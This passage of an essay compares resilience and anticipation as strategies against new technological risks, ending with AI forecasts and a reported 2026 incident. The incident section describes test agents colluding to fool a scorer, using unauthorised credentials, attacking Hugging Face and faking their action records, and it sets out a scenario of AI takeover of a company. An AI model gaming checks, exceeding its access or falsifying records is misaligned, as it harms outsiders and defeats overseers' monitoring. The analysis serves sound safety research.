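The third premise is that blocking new technologies also blocks safer ones. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and later ones improve only if somebody builds the first. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have been developed if people had demanded trial without error. According to the website Contemporary Thinkers, he also argued that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use might lead people to replace it with one they knew much less about. CFCs support both sides of the argument, because they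 made refrigerators safer but were also the unfamiliar substitute that damaged the ozone layer.

Wildavsky also thought that preventing small disturbances could leave people less able to handle large ones. He drew on the ecologist C. S. Holling, who found that populations in stable environments coped badly with extremes of climate. Foresters in the western United States, for example, put out small fires for decades, which let dead wood accumulate and made some later fires burn much hotter. But prevention does not always have this effect. Getting rid of lap joints, for example, did not make the remaining boilers more dangerous.

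### When to anticipate

Wildavsky still saw a place for anticipation. He chose between the strategies based on how predictable a danger is and how much people know about how to respond to it.

| | Little knowledge of what to do | Much knowledge of what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable danger** | More resilience, less anticipation | Anticipation |
| **Unpredictable danger** | Resilience | More resilience, less anticipation |

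Anticipation works for a river that floods every spring, because engineers know roughly when the water will come and how to build a bank against it. Nobody can predict which house will catch fire, but people know how to put fires out, so a town keeps a fire brigade. Experts can be fairly sure that another influenza pandemic will come, but they don't know which vaccine will work against it. In early 1896, X-ray burns were unpredictable and hard to treat.

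The table leaves out how bad the first error would be. Mirror bacteria would be hard to predict in detail and nobody knows how to control them, so the table's strategy for them is resilience, but Adamala and colleagues doubt that anyone could recover from a release. Wildavsky recognised this kind of exception. He and Weiner wrote that people need to anticipate difficulties from which they could not recover, which is close to Bostrom's later argument, and in *Searching for Safety* he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. The table therefore works only after someone has judged whether people could recover from the first accident, which takes some foresight.

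### Who suffers the first error

An error may kill people even if society recovers from it. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019) make this objection in *Variability*, citing the airport at Faro in Portugal, where an airliner crashed in 1992 and more than 50 of the 340 people on board died. The airport reopened within 24 hours, so as an airport it was resilient. The three engineers also imagine a system that needs one human operator. If the owner can replace a dead operator immediately, the system keeps working however many operators die.

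Wildavsky partly answers this objection in his letter. He argued that every policy carries some risk, so the question is who will bear which risks, and that the extra cost of safer alternatives falls heavily on poor people. This is a good reason to count the harm that precautions do. But Ale and colleagues are right that someone who measures only whether a system recovers can leave out its victims. Consent also matters, because a passenger may not know that an aircraft is unproven, while a test pilot has agreed to fly it.

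### Resilience engineering and its critics

Ale and colleagues were criticising resilience engineering, a school of safety research that studies how people keep a system working when conditions differ from what its designers expected. Erik Hollnagel, one of its founders, says that managers usually try to make as few things as possible go wrong, an approach he calls Safety-I. In his alternative, Safety-II, managers try to make as many things as possible go right and treat workers' ability to adapt as a resource.

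United Airlines flight 232 shows why that ability is valuable. In 1989, one of its engines broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to steer. The designers had thought this so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it. The pilots learned to steer by varying the power of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

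Ale and colleagues worry that trust in such improvisation discourages analysis. Relying on people to cope looks cheap because a company avoids paying to study possible failures and to buy any equipment the study might show it needs. Hazards that the study would have found then come as surprises. An organisation that has always coped may also not notice that its equipment is deteriorating until, for example, a bridge collapses.

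In *Safety III* (2020), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that designers should eliminate hazards where they can and control the rest from the earliest stage of a design. The blog post *System safety* (2018) gives an example from the nuclear industry. Some radioactive solutions can start a chain reaction if too much collects in one place. A plant can store them in containers that nobody can physically bring close together, so its safety doesn't depend on a worker remembering a rule.

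In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) doubts that people can learn much about safety by studying what goes right. A worker may do something dangerous every day without an accident because the other conditions needed for one have not yet occurred. Leveson adds that a long run of success makes people overconfident, as it did at NASA before the loss of Challenger. "Going right" is also ambiguous, since a chemical plant can meet its daily production target while it pollutes its surroundings.

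Leveson also argues that operators can adapt only if the design allows it. After the flood at Fukushima, operators collected batteries from cars to power some instruments, but they could not improvise enough electricity to cool the reactors. Following the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, Leveson wants designers to make errors easy to see and reverse. To correct errors, operators need accurate information, several ways to intervene and enough time to act.

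A defender of Hollnagel could reply that no design covers everything. Leveson agrees, and says people should remember this when deciding whether to build extremely dangerous systems at all. She also acknowledges that Hollnagel wants organisations to add his practices to their existing safety practices, so the practical disagreement is smaller than her criticism suggests. Flight 232 supports both positions, because the pilots improvised skilfully but relied on engine controls that still worked without hydraulics. The manufacturer later added a valve to keep some hydraulic fluid in the system after similar damage.

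### Measures that don't need a named hazard

Several common precautions protect people from some hazards that nobody has identified. Each relies on a different mechanism, and each leaves gaps.

A safety margin makes something stronger than the known dangers require, so it can also protect against dangers nobody foresaw. John Roebling designed the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge to be six times as strong as necessary. In 1878 his son Washington learned that a contractor had been fraudulently supplying defective wire, much of which was already in the cables. He calculated that the cables would still be about five times as strong as necessary, so he left the bad wire in place and added some good wire.

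A margin like Roebling's covers things the risk assessor left out. Wildavsky objected to adding caution at the end of an assessment because the assessor has already allowed for how bad each outcome would be, but that holds only for outcomes the assessor considered. However, such a margin protects only against more of the same kind of stress. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge could withstand the steady push of a strong wind, but in 1940 a wind of about 40 miles an hour made it twist until it collapsed.

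Containment puts a barrier around something dangerous, so it can work whatever causes the release. When part of the core melted at Three Mile Island, the building around the reactor kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. The biologists at Asilomar also relied on containment. Containment can't help with a substance that people release on purpose because they think it is harmless, as they did with CFCs. An accident can also breach the barrier. At Fukushima, hydrogen leaked from the overheated containment vessels and blew apart the buildings around them.

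Starting small, with the option to stop, as in Popper's piecemeal engineering, limits how many people an unforeseen accident can hurt. In 2006 researchers in London injected six healthy volunteers with an experimental drug, TGN1412, at intervals of about ten minutes. The dose was 1/500 of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, but all six men became critically ill before recovering. If the researchers had waited a day after the first injection, they would have harmed one man instead of six.

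Small trials often miss harm that is slow or rare. If a drug kills one user in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one such death. Starting small also offers little protection against something that can spread by itself.

People can also monitor a system for anything unusual, without first deciding which fault to look for. In 1981 Sandra Ford, a technician at the American Centers for Disease Control, noticed repeated requests for a drug used to treat a rare pneumonia. The patients were young men with no known reason to have it, and her observation helped doctors discover AIDS. In an expanded version of their paper, Ale and colleagues describe a project that applies a similar idea to chemical plants. Its analysts search the plants' ordinary operating records for dangerous combinations of conditions, including those in which each reading looks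 acceptable by itself.

Monitoring can still find a hazard too late. The virus that causes AIDS had been spreading for years before doctors noticed the disease. Monitoring also produces false alarms. If a plant has 200 instruments and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm on any day, there will be at least one on about 18 per cent of days. People may also doubt a correct reading. A NASA satellite recorded the Antarctic ozone loss, but software marked the very low values as possible errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when a British team published its own results in 1985.

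Confidential reporting reveals warning signs that workers might otherwise hide. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their mistakes to a national system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. Such reporting can't help with a danger that nobody notices or one that causes no near misses.

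Reserves are money, supplies and skills that people can use against whatever happens. Wildavsky recommended a variety of energy sources for this reason, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were likely to dominate. Japan relied on its other energy sources after Fukushima. It had been getting more than a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power, and by May 2012 it had shut down every reactor. Companies made up most of the difference by burning more gas, oil and coal, which meant spending heavily on imported fuel and emitting a lot more carbon dioxide. Reserves don't help when a danger destroys them all at once or kills people before anyone can respond. They also look wasteful in years when nothing goes wrong, which tempts managers to cut them.

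### Knowledge and wealth as protection

David Deutsch and Jason Crawford think that a society's general knowledge and wealth protect it from dangers it hasn't foreseen. The Covid-19 vaccines are good evidence for the claim about knowledge. Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. Researchers had spent decades developing the method behind those vaccines, largely for other diseases. But anticipation also helped. After outbreaks of two related viruses, SARS and MERS, scientists expected more such outbreaks and studied the protein that the vaccines would later target.

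Wildavsky summed up the argument about wealth as "richer is safer". In a passage that *Carrying the Fire* quotes, he compared the Los Angeles earthquake of 1971 with a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, the following year. He wrote that the Managua earthquake killed tens of thousands. Most estimates are between 4,000 and 11,000, still far more than the 65 or so who died in Los Angeles. Wealth explains only part of the difference, because the faults in Managua ran under the city centre. California had also been tightening its building rules since an earthquake in 1933, so some of the safety its wealth had bought came from anticipating earthquakes.

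Wealth doesn't guarantee a good response. In 2020 the United States recorded about 350,000 deaths from Covid-19, while Vietnam, a far poorer country, reported 35. Vietnam had closed its borders early and imposed strict quarantines.

If wealth does protect people, an expensive precaution can cause deaths by making people poorer. Suppose every 20 million in lost income leads to one extra death. A rule that costs 100 million and saves three people would also kill five. The weak point of this argument is the 20 million figure. Rich people live longer than poor people partly because illness makes people poor, so simply comparing the two groups exaggerates how much protection money buys.

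The argument is strongest for dangers that people don't create, such as earthquakes and natural diseases. More knowledge improves defences against earthquakes without making earthquakes more dangerous. When people create the danger, new knowledge can produce both the danger and the defence, so safety depends partly on which comes first.

### Choosing which technology comes first

Nick Bostrom proposes developing defences first, an approach he calls "differential technological development". In the earlier example of a new weapon, waiting ten years for the defence created an 18 per cent chance of disaster. Stopping all research for five years before either the weapon or the defence existed would delay both and leave that chance unchanged. Bringing only the defence forward by five years would reduce it to about 10 per cent.

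Planners seem to need the foresight that Popper and Deutsch say they can't have. They can't plan the order of inventions nobody has thought of yet. But once somebody has described a technology, conditional predictions may be enough. Filters that remove germs from indoor air should work against most airborne infections, including new ones. The warning about mirror bacteria is also conditional. Planners can decide to develop better filters before anyone makes a mirror bacterium, even if they don't know when either will be possible.

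Planners can also misjudge which technologies are protective, as people in 1930 would probably have done with CFCs. The more harm such a mistake would do, the more reliable a planner's judgement must be. Suppose she gains 10 by speeding up a protective technology and loses 10 by speeding up a dangerous one. She needs to be right more than half the time. If a mistake would lose her 100, she needs to be right more than 91 per cent of the time. It therefore makes sense to begin with defences that could do little harm if she has misjudged them, such as air filters. She would need much better evidence before supporting research that creates a more dangerous virus to design a vaccine against it.

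Delaying a dangerous technology is usually harder than speeding up a defence against it, because a delay requires the cooperation of everyone who could build the technology. By contrast, a single country can improve ventilation in its own schools and hospitals to prepare for a new disease. This would reduce ordinary infections even if the new disease never appeared, so the decision depends less on forecasts.

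## Artificial intelligence as a disputed case

People who want society to act on foresight and people who distrust it both cite artificial intelligence (AI) as an example. The first group worries that humanity might not recover from the first accident caused by a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Sceptics reply that nobody can describe such a system well enough to predict what it would do. Researchers published theoretical warnings about AI long before anyone could build a very capable system, and by 2026 people could compare some of those warnings with the behaviour of real systems.

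### Warnings from before capable systems existed

In 2002 Bostrom imagined programmers mistakenly making a subgoal into a superintelligence's final goal. Someone asks the system to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom stated the scenario's assumption that the system's intellectual advantage would give it the power to do this.

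The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal could be dangerous, even without a programming mistake, because it is more likely to achieve its goal if it has more resources and if nobody switches it off. His example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Without special precautions, he wrote, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The argument assumes that the system pursues its goal consistently and can foresee the effects of its actions.

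*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, dealt with less powerful machines. One of the five problems it described was reward hacking, in which a system achieves a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera.

This last warning, about reward hacking, also rested on observed cases. Omohundro had described one from Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that rated its own rules by how much they contributed to discoveries. One rule got a high rating by adding its name to the list of contributors whenever another rule did well. In December 2016 OpenAI reported that a system playing a boat-racing game had learned to circle a lagoon collecting points and never finish the race. Researchers could therefore study reward hacking in harmless early cases. Nobody could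 test Bostrom's story in the same way without building something close to a superintelligence.

None of the three warnings included a date. They described what would happen if people built a certain type of system, and Popper and Deutsch allow this kind of prediction.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by giving commands to a computer. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two employees of the research organisation METR and a contractor from Redwood Research examine the records for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest independent account.

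OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But a flaw in the test had made the tasks impossible for many agents, and some of those agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together mostly on ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

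The agents had already worked out the answers illegitimately, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject those answers. This central belief was false. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they had.

| Earlier prediction | What METR found | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Systems will game the measure of success (2016) | Hundreds of agents worked on deceiving the scorer | Closely |
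| Systems will seek resources and access whatever their goal (2008) | Agents used passwords and computers that nobody had given them | Closely in kind, on a small scale |
| Systems will try to preserve themselves (2008) | Some agents risked ending their own runs to gather information for others | Poorly |
| A subgoal becomes the final goal, with disastrous results (2002) | Agents broke into a company to learn how a test was scored | Loosely, and without the power that Bostrom assumed |

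The fit in the third row is not quite as poor as it looks. Agents that recruited others for risky experiments looked for agents that expected to fail anyway or were running out of time, so the volunteers often had little to lose. Still, METR found that agents were generally willing to help other agents, and Omohundro's argument gives no reason to expect that from a system whose only goal is its own task.

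Even when a prediction closely matches the observed behaviour, that does not prove the theory behind it was right about the cause. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose during training. Alexander Fleming correctly predicted that bacteria would resist penicillin but was partly wrong about how this would happen.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes that the number of agents involved, their messaging, their interest in the scorer instead of the answers, their sacrifices for the group, and their efforts to falsify their own records were among the things she had not expected. At least 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 records METR examined contained faked commands, all apparently small tests.

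Although she was surprised, researchers had discussed collusion between AI systems for years, and the forecast *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes hundreds of thousands of copies of one model working together against their makers. But no well-known earlier forecast seems to describe details such as agents recruiting other, doomed agents for experiments, or hundreds of them working for days to defeat a check that did not exist. The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions but ignored the record of their reasoning, which revealed the plan.

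### Why the incident does not confirm the extinction forecasts

Cotra writes that, compared with earlier cheating by AI, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to run a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. If the company then handed more of its work to AI, the operation could come to control the company. Once governments depended on the company's systems, the operation could take power by force. She presents this as her personal view, not METR's.

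"More than 50% of the way" is not a probability. For example, a takeover might require five steps, and the incident might have raised the chance of the first from 20 to 60 per cent. If each of the other four has a 50 per cent chance once the previous step has happened, the chance of a takeover rises from 1.3 to 3.8 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it rises from 13 to 39 per cent. The incident triples the risk in both cases, but it provides little evidence about which case is right, because the agents attempted none of the later steps.

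The agents also weren't trying to escape human control. Where their reasoning mentioned faking records, they aimed to trick the scorer, not people, and they never found a general way to do it in the period METR studied. Cotra sees a danger in this too, since agents that set out to deceive people might leave less evidence. She is right that people shouldn't count on another warning this clear, though a lack of later warnings would not show that agents were hiding something.

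The incident also does not show how often agents behave this way. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in, but most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never used the board. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results. These cases show that the July incident was not unique, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many times agents ran without trouble.

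The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the records, although they describe it as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove private information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal important to their conclusions.

### The charge that AI 2027 is prophecy

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027, with a race between the United States and China speeding up the work. In one ending AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other people slow down and keep control.

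Brett Hall, an Australian podcaster who explains Deutsch's ideas, criticised the *AI 2027* scenario in a long series of videos. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a secondhand summary of his and Deutsch's case. Following Popper, it argues that any forecast of the path of discovery is prophecy "regardless of how statistical or mathematical it looks". The post's author rejects Hall's suggestion that the scenario was written from cynical motives.

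The objection is too broad, because people have forecast the pace of some technologies without knowing what engineers would invent. The early part of *AI 2027* is mostly a forecast of this kind. The objection applies much more to the later part, which depends on what automated researchers would discover, whether anyone would find a way to control them, and how two governments would respond.

The date is the weakest part. The authors relied on time horizons, which measure the longest task a model can complete half the time, judged by how long it takes a skilled person. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the co-author Eli Lifland discussed when these horizons would become infinite. This is possible because one version of the group's model assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely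 many doublings take only 45 months:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45

If each doubling instead takes 5 per cent less time, the limit moves to 90 months, and if the doubling time is constant, the horizon never becomes infinite. The first four doublings would take about 15, 17 and 18 months respectively, so early data can hardly distinguish the three cases, and the date is, in Deutsch's terms, easy to vary. Better data may be slow to arrive because METR warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

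The AI Futures Project deserves credit for testing its own forecast and publishing a main result that was unfavourable to it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, it judged that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, though most of its qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, a milestone forecast for April 2027 would arrive in about May 2028.

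That record is hard to reconcile with the claim that such forecasting is impossible. But it is weak evidence for the rest of the scenario, because someone can extend a trend for nine months and be roughly right without knowing what will happen when machines do the research.

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of how AI would develop up to 2026 raises a similar problem. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write *AI 2027*, said in an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then corrected himself by listing errors in the forecast. For example, it had put American limits on chip exports in 2024, but they came in 2022. The forecast was impressive, but people remember it because it did well. If 100 people publish forecasts and each has a 2 per cent chance of success by luck, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will succeed this way.

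The authors never claimed to know the year, and the podcast gave the essay the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do almost any mental work a person can, might arrive by 2029.

### What the critics themselves predict

The forum post also predicts that AGI won't emerge from making language models larger, that it "requires a breakthrough in philosophy", and that AI won't cause long-term unemployment. All three predictions depend on future discoveries, so they are prophecies by the post's own standard. We can't rule out that larger models will be enough if nobody can know which ideas will lead to AGI.

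Some of its claims are about the present, so people can check them. One is that language models have no curiosity and do not choose their own problems. But the agents in July 2026 set up research projects that nobody had assigned. They guessed how the scorer worked, designed experiments and divided the work. A defender could answer that every project served the goal of passing a test, and that agents who never discovered their main theory was false are poor examples of scientific creativity. That is fair, but it replaces a claim about choosing problems with a vaguer one about real creativity, and nobody has said what observation would settle the vaguer claim.

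Deutsch is more careful. He discussed AI with the psychologist Steven Pinker in December 2023, in a conversation Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch distinguished ordinary AI from AGI, which he expects to be a person with rights, and he saw no sign that AGI was near. He compared an AGI safety researcher to a starship safety researcher, who can't identify the hazards because nobody knows what technology starships will use. He called the probability of an AI catastrophe unknowable, but he thought it reasonable to ask what would happen if somebody made a computer that did a particular thing. Omohundro's work and *Concrete Problems* address questions of this kind, so his objection applies to forecasts, not to all theory about future machines.

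Deutsch also made a prediction of this kind. He argued that nobody can make a system both creative and obedient, because a creative system must be able to change its own values or it will run into problems it can't solve. He thought forcing an AGI to work would be slavery and could provoke a revolt, so he wanted people to adjust laws and education before making one. Pinker objected that goals are separate from intelligence, so a machine could invent new medicines without wanting freedom. Both were reasoning about the safety of a machine that did not exist, which Deutsch had said made no sense for starships.

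Deutsch called the safety of ordinary AI a "much more boring" subject. He expected people to agree on a standard, as with driverless cars, and engineers to meet it. Pinker thought people could not anticipate many of the harms until they had built the systems, and Deutsch agreed. The events of July 2026 count against both opinions. Theorists had anticipated at least a decade earlier that systems would game their scores, and OpenAI's engineers failed to meet the simple standard of keeping the agents isolated. Deutsch could reasonably reply that stricter isolation is ordinary engineering and would have prevented the attack.

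Deutsch's claim that AGI is not near is much harder to test. In Deutsch and Siskin's recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he says that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. If so, no improvement in existing systems, however large, can count against his claim. He has since accepted one test. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that at a meeting on 24 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that language models might solve quantum gravity within a few years. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that he would be convinced by a model that solved it and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had found the answer.

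This makes his position testable, but no physicist has met the standard it sets. A system could fail to produce a theory of quantum gravity and still be dangerous, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### AI as a normal technology

Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes history rather than about the machines. The dispute between *AI 2027* and its best-known rival, *AI as Normal Technology*, fits that description. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the rival essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Narayanan and Kokotajlo debated the two views that June on Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025).

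Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between new AI methods, the products people build with them, and the slow spread of those products through workplaces. They expect the large effects to take decades, because organisations need time to change. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings and production lines. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

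Safety concerns slow adoption further, because failures make hospitals and regulators cautious. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet made the diagnosis.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could have usefully prepared for an industrial society but could not have predicted computers. They therefore don't try to look beyond the world they describe. They prefer to address catastrophic risks through resilience, and they think drastic measures to control a superintelligence would do much more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

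| Question about the forecast | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Does it state its conditions? | Partly, since its endings depend on whether people slow down | Partly, since slow adoption depends on firms and regulators staying cautious |
| Is its explanation hard to vary? | Not for the date, which small changes in the model move by years | More so for slow adoption than for the claim that it will take decades |
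| Does any part face a test now? | Yes, the yearly progress of AI models | Yes, how much people use AI at work |
| Does it depend on responses not yet invented? | Heavily, including ways to control AI | Heavily, including ways to adopt AI faster |
| Does it claim too exact a date or probability? | The story does, though its authors call it one possible path | Less so, since it gives only a rough timescale |

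Narayanan and Kapoor say they can decline to look further ahead because they reject the possibility of a sudden leap in AI. That is itself a forecast about future discoveries. If that forecast is wrong, people will have too little time for the adaptation their plan requires.

They also write that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its deployment rather than its development. The attack on Hugging Face is direct evidence against this as a general rule, because it happened during an internal test and the main model involved was not on sale. Slow adoption by hospitals or factories gave Hugging Face no protection. A single incident doesn't refute a claim about where most risks come from, and better security at both companies would have been a normal remedy. But the attack shows that a developer can harm outsiders before anyone adopts its product.

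Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* responds with dated probabilities. It gives a 60 per cent chance that AI will do so by the end of November 2026, and an 85 per cent chance that a system will score above 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the end of August 2026. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems from that test that models often failed, and found that at least 59 per cent rejected correct solutions. A forecaster can therefore predict a score correctly but misjudge what it measures, as Narayanan and Kapoor had warned.

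### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) worries about dangers that don't depend on wide adoption. He asks whether people will discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that would let a small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. But without modern physics, destroying a city by bringing together two lumps of metal, each small enough for a person to carry, would seem obviously impossible. During the Second World War, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said that the atomic bomb would never go off.

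Nielsen thinks that people will probably find such recipes if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would speed up the search. The idea is similar to Bostrom's black balls. Nielsen adds that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could find a recipe for a cult that wanted one, so making AI do what its user wants would not remove the danger.

If Nielsen is right, slow adoption gives little protection, because it would take only one group using the recipe once. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that discovery is slow too. New knowledge often requires experiments on people or materials, and faster thinking doesn't speed up a clinical trial. Nielsen accepts that such bottlenecks exist and expects superintelligence to remove many but not all of them, though neither side can calculate how many would remain.

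Little, if any, of his warning can be tested now, and he gives three reasons. If people can already describe a route to disaster in detail, it didn't take a superhuman mind to find it. A convincing argument would lead people to prevent the disaster. Anyone who knew a workable method of causing one would be wise not to publish it.

These are good explanations for missing evidence, but they don't replace it, since they would apply just as well if there were no recipes to find. Nielsen agrees that it is reasonable to demand a detailed argument. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, they could say which material would work and why. Nielsen admits that his own belief rests partly on intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists find the danger plausible because they have a sense of how much remains to be discovered about the physical world, which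 economists mostly lack. This may explain why some people worry more than others, but it can't show whose intuition is accurate.

### Making policy before the harm

Governments have to decide on rules while these disputes continue. The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on weak evidence may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may happen first. The 2026 edition keeps the term because the abilities of AI systems still change faster than researchers can gather evidence about their risks.

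The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* of June 2025, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing an AI safety bill, argues that governments should not wait for observed harm. It says that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great damage. The principle is right, but the example makes it look stronger than it is, because well-tested physics explains what a nuclear weapon does and nothing comparable explains what a future AI system would do. The report is more careful about extreme AI risks, saying it is uncertain whether the people who warn of them are right, but that inaction would have very serious consequences if they are.

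It recommends measures that produce evidence, such as published safety practices, outside testing, whistleblower protection and reporting of dangerous incidents. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. Such rules are worth having even if the worst forecasts are false, for the same reason that airlines report near misses.

Governments can also agree in advance to impose a stricter rule when a particular warning sign appears. How well this works depends on how often the sign comes before the disaster. Take the earlier precaution that costs 20 and cuts a 5 per cent risk of losing 1,000 to 1 per cent. Taking it at once has an expected net benefit of 20. Suppose a government instead waits for a sign, with a 5 per cent chance of a false one. If the sign comes in time before 70 per cent of disasters, the expected net benefit of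 waiting is about 26. If it comes in time before only half of them, the benefit falls to about 18, and the government should act at once. Cotra doubts that the next dangerous group of agents will be so easy to notice, and if that is right, the case for waiting is weaker.

The forecasters now disagree more about the future than about such measures. In November 2025 authors from both camps published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody had yet solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also supported outside audits of AI companies, and wanted governments to watch for any company secretly using AI to rapidly improve its own AI. But Kokotajlo's group has a newer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he discussed with Lawfare in August 2026. It sets out how governments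 could delay superintelligence, the kind of drastic intervention that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.
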